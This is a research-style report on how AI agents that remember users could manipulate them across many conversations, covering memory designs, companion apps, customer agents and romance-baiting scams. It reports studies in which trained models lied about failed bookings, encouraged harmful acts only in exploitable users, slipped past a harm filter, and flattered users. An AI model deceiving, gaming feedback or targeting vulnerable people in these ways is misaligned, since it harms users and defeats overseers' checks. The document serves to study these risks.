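# Manipulation across many conversations by AI agents that remember people

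## How agents remember people, and what counts as manipulation

A conversational agent is a program, built on a language model, that talks with people in ordinary language. Many such agents now keep records of the people they talk to and use those records days or months later. The records make an agent more useful, but they also give whoever runs it more information to use when they want something from a person. Suppose a woman tells an agent that her mother has died and that the two of them used to talk on the phone every Sunday evening. Three weeks later, on a Sunday evening, the agent sends her a message. The message might only ask how she is coping, or it might also mention that her subscription runs out at midnight.

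In this report, a session is one continuous conversation between a person and an agent, which ends with a break of hours or days. Persistent memory is information about a person that software stores after a session and uses in later ones. The operator is the company, criminal group or individual that runs the agent and gains from what it does.

### Why a model forgets, and the ways round it

Training fixes a language model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to text. After that, the model computes each reply from its context window, which is all the text the software gives it at that moment. It keeps a working cache during a conversation, but Uddin, Shubham and colleagues explain in *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) that this cache disappears when the conversation ends. Monday's conversation doesn't change the parameters either, so if the agent brings up the mother three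 weeks later, it is because software stored the fact and put it back in the context window.

The simplest way to do that is to paste the log of all earlier conversations in ahead of the new message. The log includes the woman's exact words about Sunday evenings, along with several hundred messages about recipes. But it eventually outgrows the window, and the operator pays for every token (a word or piece of a word) on every reply. Du's survey of the field, *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), adds that attention weakens over long inputs, so models find a fact less reliably in the middle than at either end.

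Summarising past sessions takes less computation, but it is prone to what Du calls "summarization drift", in which each round of condensing drops rare details and only a generic history remains after a few rounds. In Du's example, an agent that handles 50 exchanges a day has probably lost a crucial warning from the first day by the third summary. The woman's entry might shrink from "mother died, they spoke on Sundays" to "recently bereaved" to "has had a difficult autumn". To limit the loss, designers often keep some recent text whole. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent built for week-long chats with volunteers. The agent's prompt held a summary of each earlier day plus the last 20 messages verbatim.

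Retrieval leaves the record outside the window and fetches only the pieces that look relevant. Typically the software converts each note or message into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then looks up the entries whose embeddings are closest to that of the new message. This method can handle years of history in full, but the most similar entry may not be the most useful one. If the woman writes "nothing on this weekend, as usual", a search could easily return her old messages about weekend plans and miss the one about her mother.

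A user profile is a short description of the person, mostly conclusions rather than records, that goes into the prompt at the start of each session. In Du's example, a user corrects a date format on three separate days. The corrections are episodic memories, or records of particular events, while "user prefers DD/MM/YYYY" is a semantic memory, a generalization drawn from them. A profile always reaches the model, whereas a stored memory may not be retrieved. But a profile loses much of the original wording, and a wrong inference comes back in every session. Profiles can also include a person's reactions. The agents that Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues (2026) built for *MULTISESSIONCOLLAB* review each session for what the user objected to and update the profile accordingly.

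The large chatbots have moved towards keeping profiles of their users. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (June 2026) explains that the 2024 version of ChatGPT's memory relied on strong cues, such as a user asking it to remember something. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that goes through past chats and writes the memory from them. Users can read and correct a summary of this memory, which The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes as running prose under headings such as work, hobbies and travel. Anthropic and Google also rewrite memory in the background, according to *Supersede* (2026), a paper on how agents update their memories.

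### How well the memories work

*HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) compared several designs using the same model, GPT-5.6-luna with reasoning switched off. The model answered questions about earlier conversations from three benchmarks: LoCoMo, LongMemEval and the version of BEAM with histories of about a million tokens.

| Memory design | LoCoMo, % correct | LongMemEval, % correct | BEAM 1M, % correct | Tokens per question (LongMemEval) | Seconds per question, including storage (LongMemEval) |
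|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 6.8 | 15.6 | 344 | 2 |
| Replayed log | 93.8 | 51.0 | 29.9 | 127,328 | 3 |
| Extracted facts (Mem0) | 81.2 | 71.0 | 44.9 | 1,815 | 813 |
| Agent-edited profile with archive (Letta) | 74.2 | 54.6 | 45.9 | 3,098 | 106 |
| Verbatim passages, found through a graph of facts (HippoRAG 2) | 89.4 | 71.2 | 59.7 | 6,537 | 1,533 |
| Verbatim messages, found by search (MilaMem) | 81.6 | 73.2 | 57.3 | 4,155 | 571 |

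Replay scores highest on LoCoMo but does very poorly on the longest histories, where only the most recent part fits into its token budget. Systems that retrieve the original wording do best on those histories. Each figure comes from a single run of one configuration, so the small differences mean little, but the large difference between having any memory and having none is hard to dismiss.

Keeping a memory current is harder than recalling it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice changes that a user never states outright. For example, if a user who cycles to work mentions a broken leg, the model should not suggest a bike route when later asked for a commuting plan. The best existing model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 55.2% of the tests. When the old and new statements were about the same thing, such as the city the user lives in, it spotted the outdated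 fact 92% of the time when asked directly. When the question assumed the old fact was still true, it passed only 30% of the time. Goel and colleagues later got almost 70% on the same scenarios by replaying the log to a newer model, though they graded the answers differently.

Uddin and colleagues simulated histories lasting a week, a month and a quarter, and subtracted points for answers that used outdated facts. On plain recall questions, every system did worse over a quarter than over a week. One memory agent, MemoBase, fell from 43.6 to 15.2 out of 100. The memory agents all ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, so the drop in their scores is more informative than the scores themselves.

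Commercial products have improved quickly. The Decoder reports that, on OpenAI's own tests, ChatGPT's recall of facts about a user rose from 41.5% in 2024 to 82.8% in 2026. Its score for staying current reached 75.1%, which *Supersede* compares with 9.4% in 2024.

Agents with memory are weakest at forgetting on request, so a woman who tells one to forget about her mother can't count on it to do so. In Goel and colleagues' tests, MilaMem carried out 47% of the requests to delete a fact, Letta 19%, and the other memory designs none. No system carried out more than 4% of the requests to change a fact. Some of these failures reflect how the researchers connected the systems. Mem0, for instance, has a deletion function that their set-up did not expose. But even MilaMem's deletions only hide an entry from search and leave it in the raw log.

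Recall probably matters more than other aspects of memory to an operator who wants to exploit what a person has said. To time a sales pitch to a bereavement, the agent has to recall the bereavement, but some of its details about the person's cycling can be out of date.

### Where the memory sits

All of this can happen outside products from the company that trained the model. Goel and colleagues treat memory as a separate component, partly because the information lasts longer than any agent that stored or used it, and partly because several agents can share one store. In a companion app, the store is the app's database. At a bank or an airline, it may be the customer records, including notes that human staff typed years earlier. In a scam, it may be a chat log that a worker pastes into ChatGPT, a practice that insiders described to Gressel and colleagues.

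That last arrangement needs no memory feature. The model receives one session with a long first message, and the worker maintains the continuity between conversations. Switching off memory in the chatbot's settings would make no difference to the victim.

### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

Rational persuasion gives a person reasons and lets them weigh those reasons. Deception tries to make them believe something the deceiver thinks is false. Coercion uses threats. Manipulation lies somewhere in between, and Cohen (2025) writes in *An Elusive Concept* that philosophers still lack a broad theory of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* gives the common definition, influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion, and immediately questions it. The definition does seem too broad, because it would include a cheerful tone of voice, which few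 people would call manipulative.

If the agent's Sunday evening message sets out what the subscription costs and how often the woman has used it, that is persuasion, even though the operator profits. If the message falsely claims that the price will double at midnight, that is deception, and most people would also call it manipulation, since it turns her own reasoning against her. The case is harder when the agent says nothing false but holds back an accurate renewal offer until the hour when she most misses her mother's voice. The offer then works through her loneliness at that hour, not through anything about the subscription. Without a record of what she said on that Monday, the agent could pick that hour only by luck.

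Philosophers also disagree about whether manipulation requires intent. Some who think it does say a manipulator must intend to produce a faulty belief, desire or emotion in the other person, while others require only an intent to produce a particular state of mind, faulty or not. On either view, a man who upsets a friend by accident has not manipulated anyone. The objection is that people who sulk or flatter out of habit often get their way without forming a plan, and the people around them can fairly complain of being manipulated.

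Agents make it harder to avoid the dispute over whether manipulation requires intent. Someone who runs a scam clearly intends to manipulate people. But a company might train an agent to keep people talking, and the agent might learn to mention users' dead parents when they are likely to be lonely, because this prolongs conversations. Nobody at the company need have chosen that tactic. There is also no agreement on whether the model itself intends anything.

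Defining manipulation by its mechanism, as influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgment instead of informing it, covers both cases and leaves that question open. But under this definition an agent can manipulate someone without anybody being to blame, so blame has to be argued for separately. And somebody still has to decide where comfort becomes exploitation. Manipulation defined this way is also hard to measure. *Manipulation in politics* (Noggle, 2021) describes manipulation as a form of power, a means of getting people to do what they were not at first inclined to do. An experiment can record whether people did it, but showing that the influence bypassed their judgment is much harder.

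### Three settings

A companion app is a product whose agent acts as a friend, partner or confidant over a long period. Replika is a well-known example. Memory is a large part of what such an app sells, because people expect a friend to remember the important events in their lives. *ThinkFlow* (2026), a paper proposing a memory design for lifelong conversation, treats tracking a user's changing circumstances as the foundation of companionship. The operator usually earns more when people stay longer or pay for a subscription, and the record that the agent uses to console someone also contains information it could use to make leaving hard for them.

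Customer agents sell to, serve or try to retain a firm's customers, and they mostly remember purchases, complaints and account details. They are not yet very dependable. *MOMENTO* (Merin, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026) gave such agents 161 tasks, including bookings and orders, that depended on earlier sessions with a simulated customer. The most consistent model completed 78% of the tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 48% on all three. Often the agent skipped a check, such as looking up the customer's current membership benefits, apparently because the old history seemed to make it unnecessary. These lapses are mistakes rather than manipulation, but an agent with a note of which plea stopped a customer from cancelling last spring comes closer to manipulation.

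A romance-baiting scam builds a close relationship over weeks before steering the victim into a fake investment. Many people call it pig butchering, but Gressel and colleagues avoid that name because it dehumanises the victims. They interviewed 145 insiders and five victims. Most of the insiders were low-level workers who had run the fraud from scam compounds, which are guarded sites, often in Southeast Asia. Most of these workers were survivors of trafficking.

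Gressel and colleagues divide the scam into three stages, Hook, Line and Sinker. In the Hook, workers send messages in bulk, often pretending to have reached a wrong number, and sort the people who answer by wealth and by signs such as loneliness. One worker listed the details the team had to collect in the first few conversations, including job, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience, which together form a user profile compiled by hand. The Line is the long middle stage, in which workers message the victim daily, mirror the victim's interests, tell an invented life story and slowly introduce talk of successful investing. This builds exploitable trust, the kind that makes a person willing to do what the partner asks. In the Sinker, senior staff take over, bring the victim onto a fraudulent trading platform and often allow a few real withdrawals so that the early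 gains look genuine. Then they press for larger sums. When the victim tries to take the money out, they invent fees or freeze the account, and they continue until the victim has nothing left or stops replying.

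## How memory extends the feedback loop from one conversation to many

Every reaction a person has to an agent, including silence, is evidence of what works on them. Suppose the bereaved woman answers a message about her mother within a minute and ignores one about a discount. An agent with a record of both can write about her mother more often. This is a feedback loop, in which a person's reaction changes what the agent does next. The loop stops at the end of the session unless the agent has memory, which allows a reaction in October to influence a message in March. An operator who keeps thousands of such records can also use them to change how the agent writes to everyone else.

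### Three loops

In the memory loop, the agent adapts to one person through its notes on them. In the operator loop, the operator compares results across many people and changes the agent's prompt, script or timing. In the training loop, the developer of the underlying model trains it on users' ratings or on whether they come back. The developer and the operator may be the same company, as with ChatGPT, or may be unconnected, as when a scam worker pastes a victim's messages into a chatbot.

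| Loop | What changes | How fast | Who can see the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Notes about one person | After each message or session | The operator, and the person if the app shows them the notes |
| Operator | Prompts, scripts, timing, offers | Hours to weeks | The operator; each user sees only their own version |
| Training | The model's parameters | Hours to months | The developer; everyone else sees only how the new model behaves |

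*MERIT* (Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) builds an explicit memory loop into an agent that sells car insurance renewals. The software keeps a weight for each persuasion strategy, such as logical or emotional appeals, and after every turn it adjusts the weight of the strategy just used according to how ready the customer seems to commit. It also keeps running estimates of the customer's trust and sensitivity to price, and a log of earlier haggling. A second model goes through the customer's past conversations, picks the most persuasive of three possible replies at each turn and writes down why it suits this customer. The agent receives all of this as text in its prompt.

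The customers were 60 simulated personas with ten years of annual renewals, and another model scored the replies for persuasiveness. On a small model, the full system scored 4.10 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for the same model without memory. But removing any one component cut the score to below 2.6, worse than having no memory, so the design looks brittle. On a stronger model, the full system barely beat an agent that just kept summaries, by 4.74 to 4.68.

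A memory loop can help early in a relationship. When Mehri and colleagues ran simulated users through 20 sessions, the agent's notes reduced the number of corrections users had to make, and most of the improvement came in the first five sessions.

The operator loop is older than language models. Businesses have long used A/B testing, in which they send two versions of a message to random groups of customers and keep the one that sells more. *A Reinforcement-Learning-Enhanced LLM Framework for Automated A/B Testing in Personalized Marketing* (Feng and Dai, 2025) describes an automated system in which a language model writes the versions and a learning algorithm assigns them to users in real time, updating its choices from clicks and purchases. The operator doesn't need access to the model's parameters. A scam manager could run a crude version by tracking in a spreadsheet which opening messages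 got replies.

The training loop used to be slow but is getting faster. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed 15 versions of the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger between January 2024 and April 2025, about one a month. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes a coding agent that gets a new version every five hours, trained on users' interactions with the previous one. Training on fresh data seems to increase engagement. Nie and colleagues trained the same starting model once on conversations with its latest version and once on conversations with older versions, and the model trained on the fresh conversations got 10.6% more engagement per active user.

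People outside the company can see very little of this. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) applies inverse reinforcement learning to transcripts of companion apps, inferring the rewards that would best explain a system's behaviour. This method can show what an app acts as if it were rewarded for, but not whether the behaviour came from training, the operator's prompt or notes about that particular user.

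### What a relationship reveals

A relationship produces more kinds of evidence than a single conversation does. This evidence includes whether the person replies, comes back the next day, discloses something private, buys something or, in a scam, transfers money to a fake trading platform.

Most of these signals are easy to measure. The software already stores timestamps and payment records, so a simple database query can count replies, returns and purchases. In a scam, the criminals see the transfer arrive in their own account. Disclosures are harder to count because somebody has to recognise them, but a language model can do that too. It can also find feedback in the messages of people who never press a rating button. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used GPT-4o to sort users' messages from WildChat, a collection of more than a million ChatGPT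 conversations. They found that 26.5% of the messages were further attempts at a request that included some feedback, such as a correction or a clarification, while only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction.

Meta's engineers tried several signals for judging single replies, including whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes and whether they reacted with a heart or a thumbs-up. Nie and colleagues judged a whole version of the model by two measures over a week. Engagement breadth is the average share of periods in that week in which a user engages at all, and engagement depth is the amount of engagement among users who engage.

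In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it cares less about time spent than about whether people got what they came for. It also pays attention to whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, since this shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". But returning is weaker evidence of usefulness than OpenAI suggests, because people go back to slot machines as well as to good doctors, and a log of visits looks the same in both cases.

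### Which message earned the money

The most valuable signals tend to arrive late. Suppose a scammer sends a victim 20 messages a day for 50 days, and the victim then transfers $10,000. Any of those thousand messages may have led to the payment, such as the photograph of a dog on day 4 or the story about a sick aunt on day 23. Or perhaps the victim got a bonus at work that week and would have sent the money to anyone with a convincing website.

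Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. *MICA* (2026), a paper on training models for emotional support, explains why it is hard even in simulation. A single reward for a whole dialogue gives little information about which turns deserved it. A researcher could compare different replies at the same point in the conversation, but each reply leads to a different continuation, so the number of conversations to simulate grows exponentially. Training a second model to estimate how well the conversation is going avoids that, but its errors can build up over a long dialogue. With a real person the comparison isn't possible, because nobody can go back to day 23 and repeat the conversation without mentioning the aunt.

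Even within one conversation, ratings can credit the wrong message. Nie and colleagues found that users often gave a thumbs-up to an answer rather than to the useful clarifying question before it, so a model trained to predict those ratings scored long answers above clarifying questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when people and agents exchange thanks and good wishes. The ratings therefore favoured sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

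One way around the delay is to reward something that happens sooner. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes this approach at Pinterest, a site where people collect images. Its engineers reward recommendations for what users do soon afterwards, and they found that sessions they count as successful correlate with more active days over a fortnight. An agent's operator could similarly reward the agent when a victim discloses something on day 5, rather than waiting to see whether the victim transfers money on day 50. This will sometimes reward disclosures that don't lead to a transfer, since a talkative victim may have no savings.

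Another way is to evaluate whole conversations instead of individual messages. *UserRL* (2025) reports experiments in which scoring the conversation as a whole trained agents better than distinguishing finely between turns. An operator can do something similar by comparing complete approaches, such as two invented life stories, and keeping the one that brings in more money. This requires testing the approaches on many people, and the smaller the difference between them, the more people it takes.

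### How many tries it takes

Take two ways of opening a message. People answer the first 30% of the time and the second 50% of the time, but the operator doesn't know this yet. A standard test allows a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none (5% significance) and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (80% power). The number of tries needed for each opening is roughly

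n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two response rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance and power. With 0.3 and 0.5, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.46 / 0.04, or about 90 tries of each opening.

Each conversation has only one opening, so 180 openings require 180 conversations. An agent that writes to one person twice a day, using each of two openings once a day, needs 90 days. An operator with 100 users can pass 180 in one day by sending both openings to each user.

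The 90-day figure is optimistic because the tries aren't independent. Someone won't react to the fortieth message about their mother as they did to the first, and their grief will change over three months anyway. Small differences also take too long to detect with one person. To tell 30% from 35%, the operator needs about 1,370 tries of each opening, which would take nearly four years at two messages a day. A companion app with 1,400 users could still do it in a day.

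Pooling results across people, however, only finds what works on most of them. Suppose half the users answer nostalgic messages 80% of the time and jokes 20% of the time, and the other half do the reverse. Both kinds of message then get a 50% response overall, so a pooled comparison finds no difference, however many people it includes. For one person, the formula gives about seven tries of each kind to detect the difference, although it is only a rough guide at such small numbers. An agent that remembers this person could therefore find what works on them in about a week.

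An operator can combine the two by starting everyone on the approach that works best overall, then using memory to adjust it for each person. Kirti and colleagues did something similar when they generated simulated sales conversations. Each customer started with the same table of strategy weights, which then shifted according to how that customer's conversations went.

All these figures are for someone who wants to be fairly sure before choosing, but an agent rarely needs to be. After ten tries of each opening, the 50% opening will be ahead about 76% of the time and behind only 12% of the time, with ties making up the rest. Adaptive methods, such as the "bandit" algorithms that choose adverts, use this by favouring whichever option is ahead while still trying the other now and then. If they guess wrong, usually the only result is an unanswered message. An agent can also learn more from one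 sentence, such as the woman writing that she hates being cheered up, than from a fortnight of response rates.

### Training on what users like

The training loop also pools reactions, but a simulation showed that it can find more than what works on most people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In each round, the model talked to users, and training on their ratings then made its well-rated replies more likely.

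Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one task, the model's ticket-booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it, and the model learned to say that the booking had gone through. In another, the model acted as a therapist and learned to encourage users who said they wanted to do something like take drugs or steal.

The researchers then made only some users in the therapy task "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The background text for these users suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity than it had before training.

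To do this, the model had to tell users apart, which it did using background text in its context window, where persistent memory puts a user profile. Williams and colleagues point out that paid annotators are usually anonymous to the model, so training on their ratings only lets it exploit weaknesses that many annotators share. If the ratings come from users the model knows something about, it can learn which weakness goes with which kind of person.

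Neither of the fixes they tried was reliable. Adding safety examples to the training data did little, even when they made up as much as three quarters of it. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some tasks, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying and began talking users out of the trip instead. When asked to reason in a hidden scratchpad, one trained model almost always justified its harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being. Anyone searching that reasoning for malice would mostly have found concern for the user, though written reasoning may not reflect what actually drives a reply.

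The study used only simulated users, and each conversation lasted one or two turns. When the researchers trained over as many as ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase much further. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that simulated users were more sycophantic than the models they talked to, whereas real users were less sycophantic than the models. The rates in the training experiment are therefore a poor guide to the rates among real people. The main argument requires only that a few real users reward replies that harm them and give some sign of who they are.

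*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) later found a similar result in models trained to compete for simulated customers. A 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

A related problem affected real users after OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Friday 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

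OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and brought in fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

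Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an investigation for The New York Times, report that in A/B tests users preferred the update's replies and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that the update felt off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of these results. OpenAI then replaced it with the March version, which Sam Altman, the chief executive, had also counted among the updates that were too sycophantic.

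In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. That is probably right about the thumbs-up ratings, but whether users return the next day is a longer-term signal, and it favoured the same version. Using longer-term signals helps only if the company measures something better than whether people came back. The episode is also weaker evidence of targeting than the simulation, since users complained about flattery in general and nobody has shown that the model singled out vulnerable people.

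### Training across sessions

More recent work brings longer histories into training, though usually one piece at a time. Meta's character model comes closest to training for retention. Seven of the eight versions that Meta released after the public launch increased engagement in week-long tests, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. But the training itself improves only the next reply to a fixed conversation, and the engineers use the week-long results to decide which version to keep. This selection can still favour a manner that brings people back, even though no version learned to plan for later conversations.

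Nie and colleagues also found that optimizing too hard for predicted approval backfires. For one version, their reward model, trained on user conversations, scored the new replies higher 70.7% of the time, yet depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. They now aim to keep that win rate below 65%. They also use predicted thumbs-up ratings only to help choose training examples, because a model trained directly on the ratings could too easily learn to exploit them. These precautions protect engagement, which isn't the same as protecting users. The main response metrics they list cover features such as refusals, preachiness and emojis, but not dependence.

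Jin and colleagues connect training to a person's history more directly. Their software summarises a user's past conversations as a persona, generates 64 possible replies to a request and uses a reward model to score each reply based on that persona. Training then favours the highest-scoring reply over the lowest. The score predicts what the user would like and doesn't depend on whether they came back.

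Training can also improve the notes themselves. Mehri and colleagues rewarded a model for writing notes that captured every correction a simulated user had made during a session. Before this training, giving one small model a memory lowered its users' success at their tasks by about one percentage point, but after training, memory raised their success by 3.4 points. The same method could presumably teach an agent to note which appeals a customer gave in to, if a developer chose to reward that.

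Online shops already train systems frequently on user behavior and measure whether users return, though these systems don't hold conversations. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a system that suggests searches on the homepage of Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, and trains on users' clicks every day. In a 30-day test, the system increased orders by 10.3% and the share of users who returned within a week by 3.7%.

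Research on conversation still tends to treat one dialogue as the whole task. *SocialRL* (September 2026) trains a model over many turns and rewards each utterance for its contribution to a social goal, but it doesn't count anything that happens after the dialogue ends. None of these systems trains a conversational agent on a reward that comes several sessions later. A developer who wanted to do so would have to wait weeks for each result from real people or use simulated ones. The simulated users in *PRISM-X* reacted to the model differently enough from real people that long conversations with them may drift increasingly far from human ones.

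## Four views of how serious the danger is

Researchers disagree about how much harm these feedback loops will do, partly because they study different operators. Fraud researchers ask what criminals could do with an agent that remembers its victims, while researchers who study companion apps and chatbots ask what lawful companies already do with one. Within each group, some see a serious danger and others think the evidence doesn't justify that much fear, so there are roughly four views. Few writers fit neatly into one. Gressel and colleagues, for example, argue in detail that criminals will automate romance scams, but they also give some of the best reasons to doubt that it will happen soon.

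### Automated relationships are a new danger

The case for this view starts from how a scam compound divides its labour. In a Myanmar operation of about 300 people that Gressel and colleagues mapped, 87% of the staff worked on the Hook and the Line, which consist mostly of scripted texting. New workers needed no experience, because managers gave them playbooks. One Malaysian survivor recalled that "we just had to copy and paste", though the training also covered personality types and how to give a target "emotional value". Workers can even take turns playing the same character within one relationship. The victim is therefore already attached to a character that different workers continue by using the chat log, and a language model can do the same.

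Gressel and colleagues think criminals have four reasons to replace coerced workers with AI models. Models could cost less than workers who need food, beds and guards. They can hold many conversations at once, in many languages. They may also be better than a coerced worker at winning trust. And they can run on rented computers almost anywhere, so they don't need a compound that police can find and raid.

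Cheaper trust-building might also change whom scammers target. The Line takes so much work that compounds drop people who have little money, reply rarely or keep expressing doubts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that courting someone for several weeks costs $200 and one person in 50 ends up paying. To break even, scammers need $10,000 from each person who pays. If courting costs $20, they need only $1,000. Automation could therefore raise the profits of existing scams and also expose people whom scammers now ignore, such as the bereaved woman, who might be safe today only because her savings are too small to interest them.

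Criminals may not need the best models for this kind of manipulation. In *Cheap Date?*, Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026) ran romance scams in a simulated online environment to estimate their cost. The safety features of the most advanced models held up, and very small models weren't capable enough. But mid-sized open models, whose parameters anyone can download, could do the work for a fraction of the cost of human labour. If a gang runs such a model on its own computers, the developer can't stop it by banning an account.

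Lesley Land, an academic quoted in a Valentine's Day article by the Australian university UNSW (2026), says older romance scams need "constant human input for continuous grooming", whereas agents could plan, act and learn on their own. Gressel and colleagues go further and expect full automation to become inevitable as models get cheaper, gangs copy profitable rivals and governments close compounds. But they also expect people to keep handling the Sinker, so their prediction is firmer for the weeks of conversation before it.

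### Models mostly speed up old frauds

OpenAI makes this argument in its reports on the accounts it bans. Its *Scam operations* (2025) describes most of the activity as "fitting AI into existing scam playbooks, rather than creating new playbooks". Scammers mainly asked ChatGPT for simple things, such as translations. One scam centre, probably in Myanmar, also used it to assign desks and dormitory places, which it wouldn't have needed to do if agents had replaced its workers. OpenAI also estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it for scams.

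A later report, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), examines why some operations succeed. In a covert influence campaign, some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. OpenAI thinks the difference probably came from the popularity of the accounts that posted them, since AI wrote all of the posts. It makes a similar argument about scams, which criminals ran by letter and telegraph in the nineteenth century. A gang still has to get even a charming agent in front of people who might pay.

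OpenAI's best example is a network it calls Date Bait, which probably operated from Cambodia. The network automated more of its conversations than most, using a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist at a dating agency. But the gang still bought social media adverts aimed at Indonesian men with expensive tastes, and still had separate teams for finding targets, running the reception and supervising. A "mentor", who used ChatGPT to write and translate messages, then pressed each target for larger and larger payments.

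Other accounts of how these gangs work support the same conclusion. In testimony to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Maimon says that large romance fraud networks have an organizer who sets the strategy, an extender who recruits scammers and finds partner networks, an executor, and people who move the money. An agent that chats with victims doesn't do all of these jobs, since it doesn't launder the money. The insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed said that gangs entrust the Sinker to their most skilled staff because one mistake can waste weeks of grooming. They also said trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for access to models, and none reported that a gang had fully automated the Line.

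Tests of the models offer some support. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that current models gave minimal practical help with complex fraud, including romance scams.

One weakness in this case is that OpenAI can only report on people who use its models. Its reports would miss a gang running an open model on its own machines, or one that OpenAI failed to notice. Another is that Mai and colleagues measured how much a model assists a criminal. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), which tests whether models will run a marketplace scam themselves, distinguishes such help from completing the scam alone. A model could give poor advice on organising a fraud and still be very good at texting a lonely person every day.

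### The larger problem is lawful

An operator can profit from someone's attachment without breaking the law. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of humanlike AI, says that once people see a system as a friend or partner, its "apparent concern can become a channel of influence". The review cites *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), in which Julian De Freitas and colleagues found manipulative patterns in how companion apps reply when users say goodbye, but none in one app, Flourish. The review therefore calls such manipulation a design choice, which implies that a company could drop it and that a regulator could require the company to do so.

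This problem could be larger than fraud. A scammer has to hide from the police and eventually take the victim's money, which is when many victims realise what has happened. A companion app advertises openly, charges a little each month and can continue for years. Its operator can also run the large A/B tests that make the operator loop effective. If the agent times an accurate renewal offer to the bereaved woman's loneliest hour, she may lose only the price of a subscription and has no obvious reason to complain, but the operator can use the same tactic on every subscriber at once.

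Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran randomised trials to see how people are affected over time by what they call relationship-seeking AI, meaning models that behave as though they want a relationship with the user. They distinguish hedonic responses, roughly how much people enjoy the agent, from motivational ones, roughly how much they want to go back to it. If people can come to want the agent more without enjoying it more, return visits are a poor measure of benefit.

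Consumer advocates make the charge more bluntly. Claypool (2026), in *Counterfeit Companionship*, a report for the American advocacy group Public Citizen, accuses large technology companies of sacrificing safety for profit in their companion products. According to Briefly's *Chatbots Romeos increase engagement, harm mental health*, dozens of US state attorneys general, who enforce consumer protection law, wrote to 13 companies in December 2025 about sycophantic and delusional outputs. Browning (2026), a retired judge writing in a law journal, points to wrongful death lawsuits alleging that AI companions urged teenagers towards suicide, and to the amount of personal data such apps hold.

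Not all the kinds of harm in these complaints depend on memory or on a company's wish to keep its customers. For example, a model that agrees with a user's delusion in their first conversation is also dangerous. The argument is also based mainly on companion apps. Operators of customer agents have a similar motive, since they earn more when fewer people cancel, but customers rarely grow fond of an airline's booking agent, so there is probably less attachment to exploit.

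### Memory mostly serves users

People who use these agents often want them to remember. Without memory, the bereaved woman would have to tell the app that her mother had died each time she opened it, and it would never message her to ask how she was coping. Memory also spares people from repeating corrections, as the simulations by Mehri and colleagues showed.

Companion apps may also help with loneliness. Browning warns of their harms but accepts that studies have linked them to less loneliness and anxiety. De Freitas, whose work on goodbyes supports the case against companion apps, also led a study called *AI companions reduce loneliness*. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a paper about companions that discourage users from leaving, cites both. The same app can comfort someone during a conversation and make them feel guilty for ending it.

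*Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) draws on interviews, a survey and Reddit discussions to describe how some users actively steer their AI companions towards the relationship they want. Model updates were a major threat to these relationships. Someone facing that threat may want the company to preserve more of the past, and would see a rule that limited memory as another loss.

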